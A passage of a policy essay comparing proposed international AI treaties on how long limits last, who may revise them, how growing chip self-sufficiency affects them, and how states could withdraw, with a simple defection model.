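Progress in safety is hard to define well enough to put in a treaty. Finke gives the example of an AI developer that paid people to try to make its system produce harmful content. After about 3,000 hours, none had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that relied on the smaller test would have relaxed its limit too soon. Finke therefore leaves the new organisation to set the conditions for relaxing the limit.

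All of these conditions concern safety, so none of them covers a state that wants better terms because it now makes its own chips. Finke's criteria would probably rule out a condition based on chip production, because a new factory in Shanghai is no evidence that AI has become less dangerous. He notes that a state may want to leave an agreement before it has achieved its purpose, and a state with growing chip production would be in that position. Its only options under his plan would be to claim extraordinary events or to refuse an extension.

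### Who may change the limits, and what happens if they disagree

Scher and colleagues would give control of the agreement to an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states with power over AI development could join later. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the terms quickly, because algorithms sometimes improve in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about two years of normal progress in one step. With two members, either could presumably block a change. After a jump of that size, the existing thresholds would be too loose, and the state that made the discovery would have a reason to block any tightening.

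Finke's default is the opposite. His new organisation can only propose relaxation conditions, and the parties must accept them. If they can't agree within five years, the agreement ends unless they extend it by two years. He suggests that if agreement among all the parties looks unlikely, they could name a smaller group whose consent is enough. Under either version, a government that expected to win an open race could bring one about by rejecting every proposal until the term ran out.

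Under Plan A, the two governments would raise the capability ceiling together and by the same amount, so either could block an increase by refusing to move. Other countries would follow the rules as observers with little real vote, in exchange for data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, argues that the plan is detailed about making all compute visible to governments but has no real decision procedures and contains only half of a deal.

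Aarne and Petrie describe the decision procedure in the most detail. A few major states or blocs would each hold a digital key, and chips would accept new rules only if every keyholder had signed them. A supermajority vote would be closer to the Montreal Protocol's procedure, but they expect large states to insist on a veto, since a hostile majority could write rules that slow the type of chip one state relies on.

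If the signers fail to agree and the current rules run out, every controlled chip locks. Aarne and Petrie worry that one signer could then extract concessions from the others, especially if it had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. A state with its own factories would have a similar advantage, because it could build chips without the controls and wait. A default that stops the controlled chips therefore favours whichever state depends on them least.

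The proposed remedies are to let a majority of the signers keep the old rules in force for longer, or to have locked chips fall back on a basic set of rules that allows small-scale work. If extensions are allowed, a few signers could publicly approve stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for their own data centres. The basic rules would be technically hard to build into the first generation of chips.

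### What happens when a state can make its own chips

Only Aarne and Petrie connect revision to a state's ability to make chips. The parties would have to set a threshold for which chips are powerful enough to need the guarantee processor. Software can't enforce that threshold on a state that can make its own chips, because the state could start making unrestricted chips above it at any time. Aarne and Petrie conclude that governments would need to renegotiate these thresholds continuously. They don't say how often the parties would meet, who could call a meeting, or what would happen to the threshold in the meantime.

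They also point out that no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and that states could agree to keep production divided so that none ever does. A government that has spent decades trying to end its chip dependence would probably find it hard to accept a treaty that preserves it.

Under Plan A, factories in every country would send new chips only to licensed customers, and auditors from the United States and China would check that they did. The rule would cover Huawei and SMIC as well as Nvidia and TSMC. The United States could then see all of China's new chips even if China became self-sufficient. But Beijing could expel the auditors from Chinese factories, and the United States would have less to withhold in response.

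Alexander thinks the chip supply is easy to control because all the important companies are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He thinks Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and their share of the industry's profits. American export controls support both views. The United States has usually gotten these governments to cooperate, but the Dutch firm Besi, whose machines bond chips together, still made nearly half its sales in China in late 2025.

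Scher and colleagues warn that supply chain bottlenecks are more likely to loosen if an agreement is delayed, and they treat this as a reason to sign soon. Under their proposal, growth in China's chip industry would not change the terms once the agreement is in force. Finke considers chip supply only for states outside the agreement.

None of the four proposals changes a state's limit because its chip dependence has fallen. One reason may be that their limits are the same for every state. China can't outgrow a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP the way state B outgrows a cap of 3 million chips, since the United States is under the same ban. This omission still matters because a state that makes its own chips is harder to track, has less to fear from export controls and can catch up faster after a secret breach, as Gan's model shows. Equal limits on training also leave the number of chips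 uncontrolled, so the state with more chips can run more AI systems. If the parties added a cap on chip stocks to address this, they would need terms for dividing the cap and revising the division, which none of the proposals includes.

### How a state could leave

Scher and colleagues' draft sets barriers to withdrawal, requires 12 months' notice, and keeps some duties in force after a state leaves. The notice is two months shorter than the 14 months calculated earlier as safe. The continuing duties would matter more than those two months, because a departing state would keep its chips and researchers.

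A state that left would also face the measures that Scher and colleagues intend for outsiders, which escalate from export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment to sanctions and then to direct efforts to disrupt a superintelligence project. Export controls would deter a chip-dependent state from leaving. Against a state with its own chip factories, the coalition would have to start with sanctions, and if those failed, its only remaining option would be sabotage or force. Using these measures against a departing state therefore becomes more dangerous as chip dependence falls.

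Finke would allow withdrawal after extraordinary events, with four months' notice, mainly so that members could respond to an outsider building frontier AI. If no outsider could realistically do so, he would omit the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty is a weak precedent for omitting the clause, since it let any party end it on two years' notice, and Japan did so.

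The chips that Aarne and Petrie describe would affect how quickly a state could leave an agreement. If states use them only to prove compliance, a state can abandon the agreement in a day, but its rivals will notice at once and can do the same. If the chips enforce the rules themselves, a state can't switch the rules off and has to make new chips without them, which gives the others time to react. In practice, only states able to make their own chips could then leave. A chip-dependent state would be bound for as long as its controlled chips lasted, and might refuse to sign for that reason, or hurry to build factories first.

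Alexander's summary of Plan A describes no withdrawal clause. According to Friedman, the plan deters exit by placing Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each side could destroy the other's, an arrangement known in the plan as "mutually assured compute destruction". Friedman argues that this could make a crisis worse, because each government would be tempted to seize or destroy the valuable, exposed data centres early. Nuclear submarines, by contrast, can survive a first attack and strike back.

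| Proposal | Duration | Who may change the limits | If a state can make its own chips | If the parties can't agree | Exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | Until superintelligence would be safe to develop, perhaps decades | A council of the United States and China, which may admit others | Inspectors track new chips, but the terms stay the same | The old thresholds presumably stay | 12 months' notice, with barriers to exit and duties that continue afterwards |
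| Finke | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | The parties, on proposals from a new organisation | No provision for members | The agreement ends unless the parties extend it | Four months' notice after extraordinary events |
| Plan A | A decade or two | The American and Chinese governments together | Both governments audit all chip factories, but the terms stay the same | The capability ceiling presumably stays | No clause in Alexander's summary |
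| Aarne and Petrie | No fixed term, but each set of rules expires within months | A few major states, all of which must sign | The parties keep renegotiating which chips need controls | Chips lock, fall back on basic rules, or keep the old rules if a majority agrees | A state makes new chips without the controls |

### Should the limits be permanent?

Scher and colleagues argue for near-permanent limits. A superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so one successful defection could undo decades of compliance by the other states. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and nobody can reliably predict how large a training run has to be before the system becomes dangerous. A fixed expiry date would require governments to know years ahead when the danger will have passed, and each renegotiation could fail.

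Friedman doubts that verification can sustain such an agreement. Monitoring can detect violations, but it doesn't give a state a reason to keep accepting its obligations as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also thinks Plan A may have no terms that both sides would accept. It would attract China by offering access to American algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier, but those are the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. If the agreement protected a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

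Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. A paper from NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, argues that China favours AI arms control because it is behind in several critical areas and intends to cheat, while American companies would obey the rules. If so, China's interest in an agreement would fade as it caught up, whatever the agreement said about inspections.

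Aarne and Petrie's model of a race between two states helps to show what the two camps disagree about. Count an equal agreement as worth 1 to each state and a catastrophe, or defeat in the race, as worth 0. Let w be the value of winning the race, p the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that a state wins if it defects first. A state keeps to the agreement as long as

w × (1 − p) × q < 1

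Aarne and Petrie use w = 1.5 and p = 0.1 as an example. The left side is then 1.35q, so the agreement holds unless q, the first defector's chance of winning, is at least 74 percent. They think fast detection could keep it below that.

The model assumes equal terms. Suppose instead that the old terms are worth only 0.7 to a rising state. It then keeps to the agreement only if 1.35q is less than 0.7, so its chance of winning, q, must be below 52 percent. A state with even odds in a race would be close to leaving. Aarne and Petrie also admit that a government would probably rather lose to a rival than to a catastrophe. If defeat is worth 0.3, the threshold drops to about 40 percent, so the state could defect even if it thought it was more likely to lose than win. On these assumptions, the sceptics are right that frozen terms won't keep a rising state in the agreement.

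The best reply for Scher and colleagues is that governments which had agreed to halt AI would have to believe that the risk of disaster from a race, p, is much higher than 10 percent. If p is high enough, defecting leaves even a state that is sure to win worse off. In the example with equal terms and defeat worth 0, p has to pass one third. (Aarne and Petrie give the general cutoff as 1/w, but their own inequality makes it 1 − 1/w.) If the terms are frozen at a value of 0.7 to the rising state, p has to pass 53 percent. Frozen terms can therefore last between two governments that both think a race would more likely than not end in disaster. Equal terms can last at a much lower perceived risk, which favours the identical limits in Scher and colleagues' draft over any deal that locks in a lead. They accept that their agreement would give up America's lead.

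Friedman criticises the AI Futures Project for assuming that Beijing will change its position once it understands the stakes. He argues that fear may not have this effect, because Chinese leaders could understand the risks fully and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international regime that exposes their research and limits their military.

Plan A partly agrees with the sceptics. According to Friedman, its own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be a little over 6 percent a year, and the agreement would have about a 72 percent chance of lasting five years intact and a 20 percent chance of lasting 25. Habit might lower the yearly risk over time, while falling chip dependence would probably raise it. Because of the risk of collapse, Plan A would use the pause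 for a crash programme of alignment research and doesn't count on a long halt.

In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor preferred a halt of more than 25 years or tight restrictions on the supply of compute, which he thought might gain 15 to 30 years on their own. One of the plan's authors replied that the longer halt was a serious option and "might even be better than Plan A". Another participant argued that research could continue during a long halt, and that if both governments learned of a way to build superintelligence with little hardware, each could use it in secret. The agreement would then survive only if each refused to do so for its own reasons.

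A halt would be harder to break if states dismantled existing chips and the supply chain. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Dismantling would also remove the problem of falling chip dependence, since neither side would have a chip industry to grow. The group decided against it because they want people to keep using existing AI. China would be hard to persuade in any case. Friedman notes that the Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security.

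Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can reverse, and add withdrawal periods and outside settlement of disputes. Scher and colleagues also propose building up in stages, beginning with transparency, so the two proposals differ less on the first steps than on how fast to go beyond them. A gradual approach is more likely to be signed and to survive a change of government, but its weakness is that it takes time. On the middle forecast for Huawei, China could fill a cap of 3 million H100-equivalents from one year's production by about 2029. If governments spent the years until then on hotlines and visits to declared data centres, they would reach the hard limits just as the supplier was losing its power to enforce them. Goldstein and Salib's threat, if it works through the supply of chips, has to succeed within the same few years.
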